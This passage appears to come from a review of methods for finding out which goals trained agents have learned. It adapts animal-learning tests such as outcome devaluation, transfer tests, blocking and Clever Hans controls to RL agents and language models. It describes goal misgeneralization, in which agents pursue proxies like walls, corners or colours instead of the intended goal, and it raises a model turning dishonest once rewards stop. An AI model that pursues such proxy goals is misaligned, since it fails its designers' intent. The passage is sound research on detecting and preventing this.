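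The model-free learner fails both times because it has not gone through either door since the change. The successor-representation learner has updated its reward estimates for the rooms, so it adapts to the reward change, but after the route change it still predicts that door 1 leads to the red room. The model-based learner has updated its model of the corridors and can connect them to the doors, so it adapts to the route change as well.

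People adjusted to both changes but did better after the reward change. This might be only because people learn new rewards faster than new routes, so Momennejad and colleagues also tested a change in which a place that people had learned to avoid began to give a large reward. People did about as badly as after a route change, even though only a reward had changed. A successor representation can explain this, because it records the places that a learner's usual choices lead to, and those choices had not led to this place. The researchers concluded that people combine model-based planning with a successor representation.

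Standard devaluation experiments change only the reward, so a rat that stops pressing the lever may be using either model-based planning or a successor representation. A successor-representation learner could pass a devaluation test and then fail a detour test, even though its goal is the same in both.

The same framework could explain the effect of long training. Daw and colleagues proposed in 2005 that the brain has both a model-based and a model-free system and relies on whichever gives the more certain estimate. The model-free system's stored values need a lot of experience to become reliable, so it takes over late. Some brain research fits the idea of two systems. Disrupting a rat's prefrontal cortex can make its actions habitual, while disrupting the dorsolateral striatum, a region deeper in the brain, can keep them sensitive to devaluation.

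Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, built an agent that plans only when planning seems worth the time. After 40 rewarded trials, its stored values for the two actions still overlapped, so it planned and changed its behavior right after devaluation. After 240 trials, the values were far apart, and the agent kept acting as before, although it could have worked out by planning that the action was now pointless.

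Not everyone accepts that habits are model-free learning. According to *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026), more recent accounts hold that repetition itself strengthens a habit. Neural networks may not fit the three categories either. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on planning tasks inspired by rodent behavior. It learned to use the rewards in its input. It saved partial calculations in its memory and used them when it had to choose, a method that matched neither standard model-free nor standard model-based planning.

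### Tests on reinforcement-learning agents

Researchers have run tests similar to the devaluation test on reinforcement-learning agents. *The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen et al., 2020) introduced one called LoCA, short for "local change adaptation". The agent first learns that one destination gives a reward of 4 and another gives 2. The researchers then cut the first reward to 1 and start the agent only near that destination, in a zone it cannot leave. Like a rat that becomes ill away from the lever, the agent learns that the outcome is worse without repeating the behavior that used to lead there. Afterward, it should head for the second destination from most starting points.

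Van Seijen and colleagues found that MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model, did not adapt effectively. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test and ran it on two more such agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2. Each controlled a simulated arm with two joints, with only images as input. The researchers periodically froze learning and tested the agents from starting points across the whole environment, and found that neither adapted.

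The reason was the replay buffer, the store of past events on which both agents train their models. With the old events still in the buffer, DreamerV2 kept overestimating the reward at the first destination. When the researchers cleared the buffer at the moment of the change, the agent learned the new reward correctly but forgot the rewards everywhere else. A later study, *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), gave DreamerV2 a buffer that removes old events only when they are close to new ones. With suitable settings, the agent adapted. DreamerV2's earlier persistence therefore came from old events in its buffer and shouldn't be interpreted as attachment to the first destination.

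Wan and colleagues also compared three simple planning agents in a small grid. All three learned the original task about equally well, but only one adapted to the change. It kept recalculating the value of randomly chosen places, including places it had not visited recently. The second recalculated only the value of the place it was in, so the drop in value never spread to other places. The third had learned to predict two steps ahead, assuming it would behave as it always had. After the change, these two mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. A model-free agent scored higher than either of them because it kept going to the first destination for its reward of 1. Reward alone would therefore make the model-free agent look more adaptable than these two, even though they had responded to the change and it had not.

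Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, tested the effect of training length. Their agent learned to escape from a simulated T-shaped maze using a camera image. The left exit gave a reward of 1,000 and the right exit 500. The agent had a habit component, which suggested a movement based on what it saw, and a planning component, which also received a picture of a goal. It averaged the two suggestions, weighting each by 1/σ², where σ is its standard deviation, so the less variable suggestion counted more. If the habit's σ is half the plan's, the habit gets 80% of the weight, and if it is a quarter of the plan's, the habit gets 94%.

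The researchers devalued the left exit by replacing its picture with a picture of the right exit, then watched the first two trials of 50 agents at each training length. Agents trained for 40,000 or 80,000 steps often switched to the right exit, while those trained for 160,000 or 320,000 steps switched less. Some agents started toward the left exit and then turned around.

This reproduces the animal result, but partly by design. The researchers built the two components and the rule for weighting them, so the experiment shows that this arrangement is enough to produce the effect, but not that an ordinary network would develop habits and goals of its own. They also gave the planning component the new goal directly, so the agent didn't have to work out that the left exit had lost its value.

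### Tests on language models

No published experiment appears to have trained a language-model agent with rewards, separately devalued a reward, and then tested the agent without feedback. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* turned tasks from human experiments, including tasks where rewards or routes change, into prompts for eight models that are now old. These prompts measure how well a model plans from a description, so they can't show whether rewards during training made an outcome one of the model's goals.

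The closest result on habits comes from Liu and colleagues, who replaced the task in the prompt and found that models repeated the old action more often the longer they had been fine-tuned. During training, the models' attention, the weight they give to each part of their input, also shifted from the task description toward what was in front of them. Most of these models learned by imitating recorded sessions, but one that learned by reinforcement changed in the same way. This resembles the effect of long training on rats. However, the researchers assigned a new task rather than making an outcome worthless, so a model that repeated the old action may have failed to follow an instruction rather than failed to respond to a change in value.

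Schulz and Scheuber set out how a proper test on an AI agent could work. They propose the experiment but have not run it. Their purpose is to find out whether an AI agent can serve as a model of human compulsive behavior, but the design would suit a study of goals too:

1. Train an agent to earn rewards by responding to cues. Train one copy briefly and an identical copy at length.
2. Devalue the outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless.
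3. Test both copies without feedback.

Two copies of a network start with the same weights, so a reliable difference between them after training must come from their training. Animal researchers cannot make this comparison, because a briefly trained rat and an extensively trained rat are different animals. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026), pairs of identical copies of a small language model received the same rewards, but in each pair only one copy's rewards depended on its own answers. That copy later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs.

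In the silent version of step 2, the agent has to encounter the outcome without making the trained response, as the rats did when they ate the food away from the lever. If it keeps making the response and now gets no reward, the researchers are just training it to stop. The agent must also be able to learn from the encounter. The original CoinRun agent could not do this with its weights frozen, because it saw only the screen and nothing there showed what a coin was worth.

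Telling the agent avoids this problem, but language models have read about habits and devaluation, so they may imitate the expected result. Schulz and Scheuber therefore add a told copy, which reads a description of the training history but does not go through the training. If the told copy persists just as the trained copy does, the experiment cannot show that training did more than a description would. If it doesn't persist, training probably had an effect that the description lacked, provided the told copy has shown on a separate task that it can use such a description. Even then the evidence is limited, because text in a prompt and changes to the weights may affect a model differently.

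Suppose the trained agent does persist. Schulz and Scheuber compare two explanations, using the same distinction as in the research on patients.

| Test | If goal-directed control is weak | If habit is too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Compare brief and long training | The agent persists after both | The agent persists only after long training |
| Ask which response earns which outcome | Its knowledge is poor | Its knowledge is intact |
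| Silence the link from cue to response | It still persists | It stops |

The third test is the most informative because it changes the network but not the text, so the agent cannot get the answer from the prompt. It is also the hardest to run, since researchers would have to find separate parts of the network for habits and goals, which current designs rarely have.

### Which outcome the action serves

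If an agent stops an action after an outcome is devalued, that outcome was at least partly driving the action, but it may not be the intended one. An experimenter can investigate this by devaluing each candidate outcome separately.

A test could use an agent that plans with a learned model of what brings reward and was trained on levels where the coin was always beside the right-hand wall. The experimenter makes two copies of the agent. One copy encounters coins away from any wall and gets no reward for them. The other reaches walls with no coin beside them and also gets no reward. Both copies then return to a level with the original layout, where they receive no feedback.

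| What drives the run to the right | After coins become worthless | After walls become worthless |
|---|---|---|
| The coin | Stops | Continues |
| The wall | Continues | Stops |
| A habit of running right | Continues | Continues |

Neither test is enough on its own. An agent that ignores the devaluation of coins could be pursuing the wall or following a habit. The experimenter needs a separate copy of the agent for each test because devaluation changes the agent. An agent that wrongly valued walls learns from the second treatment that walls give no reward, which removes the fault the test was meant to find.

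An animal's body largely determines what food is worth to it, but here the experimenter has changed an outcome's worth by changing the reward. An agent that stops collecting coins when they no longer earn reward may have been pursuing the reward all along, which is a poor result if its designers wanted it to collect coins regardless. Similarly, designers who reward a language model for honest answers don't want it to become dishonest when the rewards stop. An agent that has the intended goal in these cases should continue as before, but so would one that is following a habit, so the devaluation test alone cannot distinguish them.

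## Transfer tests with new combinations of features

Outcome devaluation can show that an object drives an agent's behavior, but not which features of the object matter. An agent that has learned to go to a red cross may be pursuing red things, crosses, or only red crosses. Training on red crosses cannot distinguish these goals, because the color and shape always appear together. A transfer test separates the two features by offering new combinations, such as a red ring and a blue cross, without feedback.

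The table shows what an agent trained on red crosses should choose in three such tests.

| What the agent has learned to pursue | Red ring or blue cross | Blue cross or blue ring | Red ring or blue ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red ring | No preference | Red ring |
| Crosses | Blue cross | Blue cross | No preference |
| Both, but crosses more | Blue cross | Blue cross | Red ring |
| Only red and cross together | No preference | No preference | No preference |

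The first test is a conflict test. It shows which feature matters more, but not whether the agent ignores color or just gives it less weight, because the agent goes to the blue cross in both cases. The third test distinguishes between these cases.

In *Focused and distributed*, pigeons took both kinds of test. The birds learned to sort images into two categories. One feature always indicated the category, and several others usually did. When the features conflicted, the pigeons mostly followed the reliable one. But after reaching 90% accuracy in training, they fell to 80% on images that contained only the reliable feature, so the other features had probably influenced them too. Their accuracy may also have fallen because images with missing features looked unfamiliar.

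Langosco and colleagues ran a transfer test on an agent they had trained to reach a yellow line in a maze. When the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it generally went to the gem. If the designers wanted it to pursue lines, this is goal misgeneralization.

An agent can also step on one object on its way to the other. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) measured how often this happens by making one of the two objects invisible. In their small mazes, an agent heading for a yellow line stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time, so they treated a choice rate of 80% as a full preference.

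### Overshadowing and blocking

Animals don't learn equally about everything that predicts a reward or a shock. Ivan Pavlov found one example, called overshadowing, in dogs. When a strong and a weak signal always came together before food, the weak one later had little effect on its own, although it would have become effective if he had trained it by itself.

Leon Kamin demonstrated a related effect, blocking, in the late 1960s. He taught rats that a noise predicted a shock, then presented the noise together with a light before each shock. When he tested the light alone, these rats showed little fear of it, but rats that had experienced only the combination did fear it. Both groups had received the same pairings of light and shock, so the difference came from what the first group had already learned about the noise.

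The Rescorla–Wagner rule explains both effects by giving all the cues that are present a single prediction error:

Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + αᵢ(r − V_total)

Vᵢ is the value of one cue, V_total is the sum of the values of all cues present, and r is the outcome. The learning rate αᵢ is higher for more noticeable, or salient, cues. With only one cue, the equation is the delta rule.

Suppose that a light has a learning rate of 0.1, a noise has a learning rate of 0.3, and the outcome has a value of 1. On the first trial with both, the error is 1, so the light gains 0.1 and the noise 0.3. Together they now predict 0.4, which leaves an error of 0.6, so on the second trial the light gains only 0.06 and the noise 0.18. Learning stops when the total reaches 1, with the light at 0.25 and the noise at 0.75. A light trained alone would have approached 1. In Kamin's experiment, the noise was already close to 1 when the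 light first appeared, so the error was close to zero and the light gained almost nothing.

The rule also predicts that overshadowing should grow with training, because on the first trial the light gains 0.1 whether or not the noise is present. Two drug studies are consistent with this. *Intraperitoneal 8-OH-DPAT reduces competition from contextual but not discrete conditioning cues* and *Intraperitoneal sertraline and fluvoxamine increase contextual fear conditioning* both measured how much a light made rats slow their drinking after fear conditioning. Rats trained with the light and a noise slowed their drinking less than rats trained with the light alone, but the difference was clear only after the second session. However, the rats may have learned too little in the first session for a difference to show. In the second study, the rats trained with both cues did slow their drinking when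 they heard the noise, so a general failure to learn does not explain their weak response to the light.

Blocking may not show in an animal's behavior during training. In *The serial blocking effect*, some rats learned that a light predicted a shock before the experimenters added a clicker, and control rats did not. The two groups froze by different amounts on the first trial with both cues, but not on the second. After that, only a test with the clicker alone could show whether the groups had learned different things about it.

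An experimenter can also use blocking to find out what an animal already knows. In *Role Played by the Passage of Time in Reversal Learning*, rats encountered one new cue alongside a cue from their earlier training and another new cue alongside an unfamiliar one. If an old cue limits what the rats learn about the new cue paired with it, they must already have connected the old cue with the outcome. To test in the same way whether a trained agent values red, an experimenter could reward a copy of the agent for reaching a red object with a new shape, then check whether the copy learned less than usual about the shape.

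The Rescorla–Wagner rule assumes that an animal learns a value for each cue separately and adds the values up. In configural theories, the animal instead learns about the whole combination and responds to other stimuli according to how closely they resemble it. A light without its usual noise would then have a weak effect partly because it differs from the trained combination. Similarly, an agent trained on red crosses may ignore a blue one partly because the combination is new, so this result in a transfer test doesn't show that the agent learned nothing about shape.

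### Transposition

An agent may also have learned a relation between two objects, such as "go to the larger one". Köhler rewarded chickens for choosing the darker of two shades of gray, then offered them that shade and an even darker one. They tended to choose the new shade, although they had always been rewarded for choosing the old one. Köhler concluded that they had learned the relation "choose the darker" and applied it to the new pair.

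In 1937, Kenneth Spence showed that an animal could do this without learning any relation. In his theory, reward makes an animal approach the rewarded stimulus and, to a lesser degree, similar ones. Non-reward makes it avoid the unrewarded stimulus and similar ones. Suppose size 3 is rewarded and the next larger size, 4, is not. The invented numbers below show how the two tendencies combine.

| Size | 1 | 2 | 3 (rewarded) | 4 (unrewarded) | 5 |
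|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 5 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Avoidance | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Approach minus avoidance | 5 | 6 | 4 | 0 | −1 |

The animal prefers size 2 to size 3, as if it had learned "choose the smaller". Its strongest preference has moved past the rewarded size, away from the unrewarded one, which psychologists call peak shift. An experimenter can distinguish the two explanations by offering sizes 1 and 2. An animal that follows the relation should take size 1, while one whose preferences match the numbers in the table should take size 2.

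Experiments support both accounts to some extent. Lazareva (2012) reviews the evidence in *Relational Learning in a Context of Transposition* and concludes that an animal's choices are affected by its history of reward with each stimulus and by two relational factors: how similar the test stimuli are to each other, and how similar the test pair is to the training pair. The relational factors are clearest in studies that use several training pairs and a wide range of test pairs. In *Size is relative*, wild hummingbirds learned in an average of 12 trials which of two flowers, differing only in size, held a reward. In later tests they chose the flower of the correct relative size 70% of the time, and their pattern of choices did not fit peak shift.

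Training on varied pairs can make the relation easier to learn. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* gives the example of training an animal to choose the lighter of two shades. Gray is correct next to black but wrong next to white, so an animal trained on both pairs cannot succeed by always choosing gray. An agent rewarded for collecting the larger of two coins would need similar variation. If the larger coin were always the same size in training, "collect the larger coin" and "collect coins of this size" would earn the same reward.

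### Maze agents trained on colored shapes

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young ran transfer tests with hundreds of pairs of objects to study how an agent's choices among unfamiliar objects depend on everything it was trained to pursue, including goals from an earlier stage of training. This matters because developers usually train modern AI systems in several stages.

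The agents moved around 8-by-8 mazes, which they saw as images. Reaching the goal object earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and every other step carried a penalty of 0.1. The goal was a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue, which makes 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black goals. They left out blue goals at this stage because blue and red play equivalent roles in the images. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in all.

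For the tests, the researchers added a new color, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. The resulting 24 objects form 276 pairs. Each agent ran 100 maze episodes with each pair, and they recorded which object it reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps. The tests totaled almost 3 million episodes across all agents.

Training did not require the agents to choose consistently between pairs of objects, but they mostly did. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the chance of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. For example, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A should beat C 88% of the time. They calculated the scores from three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object each agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. Excluding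 near-ties, they were right in 89.7% of cases. This figure covers a larger set of 298 agents, including some trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. A consistent agent may still have an unintended goal, such as always heading for the reddest object.

The agents' preferences resembled overshadowing. Shape usually influenced them more than color, and the cross had the strongest effect of any feature. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Red was paired with a more salient shape in the first case. Black had the weakest effect, possibly because the maze walls were also black.

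The agent that chose the yellow gem over the red line shows that shape does not always dominate. Which feature dominates depends on the network, the images and the particular features, so an experimenter has to test for it in each new setting.

Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the red cross. The second stage contained no blue objects or diamonds, so the agent had no chance to learn that they were no longer worth reaching.

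When the two goals shared a feature, the result resembled blocking. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The second stage had strengthened its preference for red. Across all the two-stage agents, a repeated feature grew stronger and the new feature beside it gained less than it otherwise would have. Some agents' performance barely dropped at the start of the second stage, because the new goal had a feature they already pursued. Their designers would have seen good performance from the beginning, although the agents had learned little about the new feature.

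### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. They call it latent policy gradients. Policy gradient methods adjust a network's weights to increase its expected reward. The model applies the same idea to ten hidden, or latent, numbers, one for each color and shape, instead of the network's 4.8 million weights. It works in four steps:

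1. Give each feature a value. The value V of an object depends on the values of its color and shape.
2. Convert values into choices. With one object in the maze, the chance that the agent reaches it is eⱽ / (1 + eⱽ). The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching nothing, which has a value of zero.
3. For each stage of training, adjust the feature values to make the agent more likely to reach that stage's goal. An extra term favors some randomness, so the goal's value stops rising at a target instead of growing forever.
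4. Compare the predicted choices with the real ones, and tune the model's 57 settings to reduce the mismatch. All the agents share these settings, which include how salient each feature is and how much training on one feature affects another.

In a simplified version, every feature is equally salient, all values start at zero, an object's value is the sum of its two feature values, and the target is 2. Each stage then splits the gap between the target and the goal's current value equally between the goal's two features:

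change in each feature = (2 − V_goal) / 2

Suppose the agent trains on a red cross. The gap is 2, so red and cross each rise to 1. The agent then trains on a red ring. Red already contributes 1, so the gap is only 1, and red and ring each gain 0.5. The final values are 1.5 for red, 1 for cross and 0.5 for ring.

In the transfer test, the agent can choose between a blue cross and a blue ring. Blue is worth zero, so the cross has a value of 1 and the ring 0.5. When the agent chooses one of them, it picks the cross with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or 62%, even though rings were rewarded last. Under the model, it reaches neither object in about 19% of episodes. The table compares other training histories, excluding these episodes.

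| Training | Red | Cross | Ring | Blue cross chosen over blue ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Red ring only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 27% |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Red ring, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 38% |
| Red cross and red ring together | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |

Order matters here because the goals share a color. If the second goal were a black ring, red would not reduce the gap, and cross and ring would both end at 1 in either order. Brown and Young also found strong order effects in the real agents only when the two goals shared a feature.

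As in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the features of an object share one error, and more salient features get a larger share. If all values start at zero, training on a red cross under Brown and Young's fitted settings gives the cross about two-thirds of the value. Training on a red diamond gives the diamond only 44% and red the rest. This matches the agents' preferences, partly because Brown and Young fitted the settings to them. The fitted model also predicts that training on diamonds makes circles more attractive, even though circles never appeared in training. The two shapes may look similar in the agents' low-resolution images.

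The researchers compared the model with simpler versions to find out which of its parts matter. The table gives the average mismatch between predicted and actual choices, measured as a KL divergence, where zero is a perfect prediction.

| Prediction method | Mismatch |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 |
| Ignores every stage but the last | 0.204 |
| Gives every outcome the same chance | 0.368 |

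The first stage clearly matters, since the predictions get much worse without it, but knowing which stage came first improves them very little. One likely reason is that the two goals share no features in half of the 96 two-stage sequences described above, so order should make little difference in those. Knowing the order helped more in a harder test, in which the researchers fitted the model to one-stage agents and used it to predict two-stage agents. The mismatch was 0.185 for the full model and 0.202 for the version that ignores order. Brown and Young suggest that their model may not yet capture order effects fully.

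All of these agents used the same network design and learning algorithm in simple mazes. The model also calculates an object's value by adding up the values of its features, so it could not represent a goal such as "red crosses and blue rings, but not red rings or blue crosses".

Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with a single random seed, the number that determines chance events such as the network's starting weights. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, and then gave each agent a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Many preferred the line and others preferred the gem, though most remained good at navigating. They attribute much of this variation to which color channel of the image each agent relied on. In another experiment with 512 agents, only one both strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and remained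 highly capable. Brown and Young's averages over many agents are therefore more reliable than their comparisons of individual agents, such as those trained on the red cross and the red diamond.

### Levels that separate the intended goal from a proxy

Testing a trained agent on new combinations of features can reveal that it learned the wrong goal. Including those combinations often enough during training can also prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied how often they need to appear.

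In training, a proxy goal usually calls for the same behavior as the intended goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls well short on the intended goal. Not every new layout distinguishes the two goals. Suppose the intended goal is for a mouse to reach a piece of cheese, and the proxy is reaching the top left corner. Moving the cheese away from the corner usually separates the goals. But if walls surround the cheese, every policy scores zero on the intended goal, and the level gives no evidence about the agent's goal.

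The researchers built three grid worlds:

- In the first, the cheese was in the top left corner in non-distinguishing levels and could be anywhere in distinguishing ones.
- In the second, the cheese was on a dish in non-distinguishing levels and usually apart from it in distinguishing ones. Reaching either one ended the episode, so the mouse could not collect both when they were apart.
- In the third, the mouse used keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Non-distinguishing levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was useful. Distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so it was mostly a waste of time.

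Each agent received three scores: one for the intended goal in each of the two kinds of level, and one for the proxy in the distinguishing levels. The agents were never rewarded for the proxy. Together, the scores distinguish agents that learned the wrong goal from agents that lack the skill to reach the intended one.

| What the agent does | Intended goal, non-distinguishing levels | Intended goal, distinguishing levels | Proxy, distinguishing levels |
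|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues the intended goal | High | High | Low |
| Pursues the proxy | High | Low | High |
| Cannot cope with the new levels | High | Low | Low |

In the key world, the researchers used the average number of keys the mouse carried as a rough proxy score, because it is hard to say exactly how much an agent that seeks keys should value them.

They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With standard training, which draws levels at random, agents in the corner and key worlds pursued the proxy unless about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish world, about 1% was enough. CoinRun agents had needed no more than 2%, so the share needed depends on the environment. Training beyond the usual 200 million steps helped a little. In the dish world, agents with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually stopped pursuing the dish, but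 when these levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps were not enough to match most of the alternative methods described below.

The dish world also shows the effect of salience. The agent's input encoded the cheese's position once and the dish's position six times. When the researchers encoded the dish only once, standard training was fairly resistant to the proxy, even when distinguishing levels were rare. Extra copies made agents much more likely to pursue the dish, similar to how a loud noise overshadows a light in animal conditioning.

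Levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal have little effect on training when they are rare, because they barely change the average score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and 1% of levels are of this kind, an agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average. A training run that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may therefore produce such an agent.

In minimax regret training, a second program looks for levels where the agent has high regret, and the agent trains on those. Regret is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's actual score. If the mouse ignores cheese away from the corner, levels with the cheese elsewhere have high regret, so the mouse gets more of them until it learns to go to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent can see the whole level and its worst-case regret is within a small margin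 of the lowest possible, its score on any mixture of the available levels is within that same margin of the best possible.

Choosing levels only by how badly the agent scores does not work, because the program then picks unsolvable levels. In the corner world, such levels made up about 80% of the collection in most training runs that used this method.

In practice, regret-based training reduced the problem without eliminating it. In the corner world, when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, standard training failed, but all the regret-based methods produced agents that went to the cheese. The strongest method, which could edit levels and was given the best possible score on each one, worked in all three worlds even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Real training programs usually must estimate the best possible score from the highest score the agent has achieved so far. In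 the key world, the agent rarely did well by chance when chests were scarce, so the estimated regret was too low. The program therefore passed over the levels the agent most needed, and the editing method did worse than standard training.

The researchers took one agent from each training setup in the corner world and tested it on 122 levels that differed only in where the cheese was. Some agents found the cheese in most places but missed it in others, so a transfer test with a single new position could have been misleading.

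Developers can use minimax regret without knowing the proxy in advance, but they need a way to generate levels that expose it. When training contained no such levels, the method worked only if the editing program could create them. The reward also has to be correct on these unusual levels, where designers are more likely to have made a mistake.

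## Perceptual shortcuts

A perceptual shortcut is a surface feature that lets a subject respond correctly without the ability or goal the experimenter wants to detect. If the shortcut leads to the same response as that ability or goal on every trial, the experimenter cannot tell from the score which one the subject relied on.

A subject that uses a shortcut to find the right response may still have the right goal. A dog that finds food by watching where the experimenter looks still wants the food. In CoinRun, an agent could have used the end wall only as a sign of where the coin was. That agent should have gone to any coin it recognized elsewhere, whereas an agent pursuing the right-hand end should have run past it.

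### Clever Hans

In 1904, a horse called Hans became famous in Germany for answering questions by tapping a hoof. Its owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed it could add, read and work out the day of the week for a given date. Hans also answered questions from some other people when von Osten was away, which made a simple hoax unlikely.

Pfungst's *Clever Hans* describes the experiments that explained these feats. The main one compared questions whose answers the questioner knew with questions whose answers nobody present knew. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans heard both.

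| Task | Correct when nobody knew the answer | Correct when the questioner knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numbers on cards | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Finding a written word | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so tiredness or an unfamiliar procedure could not explain the failures.

Tests with large blinders then showed that Hans needed to see the questioner. The horse gave 89% correct answers when the questioner was in view and 6% when he was certainly out of sight. Earlier tests with smaller blinders show how an imperfect control can mislead. Hans was right in 24% of the 25 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 72% of the 39 trials in which Pfungst could not tell whether he could. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as unseen, which raises the figure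 to 53% and would suggest that Hans could often answer without seeing anyone.

The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the number they expected, they jerked their heads up slightly, usually without knowing it, and Hans stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by controlling his own movements. In one test, he asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, and the horse tapped 14 times.

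The head movements also explained behavior that had looked like thought. Hans tapped faster when the answer was a large number, because von Osten leaned farther forward for large numbers. When the questioner's head jerk came slightly late, Hans sometimes raised his hoof for one tap too many and then drew it back, as if he had noticed a mistake.

Hans had earned the same bread, carrots and sugar whether he worked out the answer or responded to the head jerk, so nobody could tell from his training which he had learned to do. CoinRun had the same ambiguity, because its training levels always placed the coin at the right-hand end.

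### The trap tube

Simple rules can also look like an understanding of physical causes. In *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys*, Visalberghi and Limongelli (1994) tested four monkeys that could already push food out of a tube with a stick. The new tube had a hole in the bottom with a trap below it. Pushing from one end got the food out, but pushing from the other dropped it into the trap. Three monkeys did no better than chance.

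The fourth animal did better, but it may not have understood the trap. In the usual layout, the trap is in the middle of the tube and the food is to one side of it. Völter and Call (2014) explain in *The cognitive underpinnings of flexible tool use in great apes* that the animal has to insert the stick at the end farthest from the food. It can therefore succeed by following a rule about distance and ignoring the trap.

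To check, Visalberghi and Limongelli turned the tube upside down, so that the trap was above the food and could not catch it. The monkey kept avoiding the trap. This fits the distance rule, but critics have pointed out that pushing from either end now worked, so even an animal that understood the trap had no particular reason to change its habit.

A stronger control uses a layout in which the distance rule fails. Suppose the tube is 60 centimeters long, with the trap 15 centimeters and the food 25 centimeters from the left end. An animal that follows the rule pushes from the right end, which is farther from the food, and sends the food left into the trap. An animal that takes account of the trap pushes from the left and gets the food.

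Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995), in *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees*, found that two of five chimpanzees learned to avoid the trap, and their second experiment ruled out a distance rule. They concluded that the two animals probably understood the causal relation. But other rules could still work, such as moving the food away from any visible trap, so later researchers added a harmless trap that looks like the real one. In *Inhibitory Control, but Not Prolonged Object-Related Experience Appears to Affect Physical Problem-Solving Performance of Pet Dogs*, dogs had to tilt a tube with a real trap on one side of the food and a harmless one on the other, so they could not choose the correct direction just by avoiding anything that looked like a trap.

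### When the apparatus hides an ability

An unsuitable apparatus can cause the opposite error, making a subject fail a test of an ability it has. In early string-pulling tests, gibbons did poorly at pulling in food tied to strings that lay on a flat surface. When the psychologist Benjamin Beck raised the strings in 1967, the gibbons succeeded. Gibbons' long, hooked fingers are well suited to swinging from branches but make it hard to pick up a string from a flat surface, which is why they did poorly in the earlier tests.

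*Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart, 2020) describes similar cases. Great apes did better with the trap tube when they could rake the food toward themselves than when they could only push it away. Chimpanzees did better on a box with two traps when they could move the food with a finger instead of a tool. Most male marmosets are red-green color-blind and could look like slow learners on a red-green test, so researchers have tested marmosets with blue and yellow objects, or black and white ones.

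Parrots have failed most trap-tube tests, but *Recent developments in parrot cognition* notes that habits such as always choosing one side may have hidden what they understood. Researchers later gave parrots an open table with two lanes, where they could push the food container directly with their beaks. The table also had no transparent parts, which can confuse animals that have little experience with them.

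Language models have a similar problem. Voudouris and colleagues point out that a model reads text in tokens, which can contain several characters. A common number such as "100" may be a single token, while a long number breaks into pieces that don't line up with its digits. Models that seemed poor at adding large numbers improved greatly when researchers reduced this mismatch.

### Ruling out shortcuts

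Blind testing removes cues from people by ensuring that nobody near the subject, including bystanders, knows the correct response. When Pfungst tested the horse's knowledge of the calendar, it answered four of 14 questions correctly. The horse's keeper happened to be present and knew the answers to those four. Blind testing does not remove cues from the apparatus, such as the smell of food.

Counterbalancing varies irrelevant features so that none of them predicts the reward. Logan and colleagues did this with the grackles by varying which side each tube was on. But the experimenter has to think of each feature first, and controlling for one can turn another into a shortcut.

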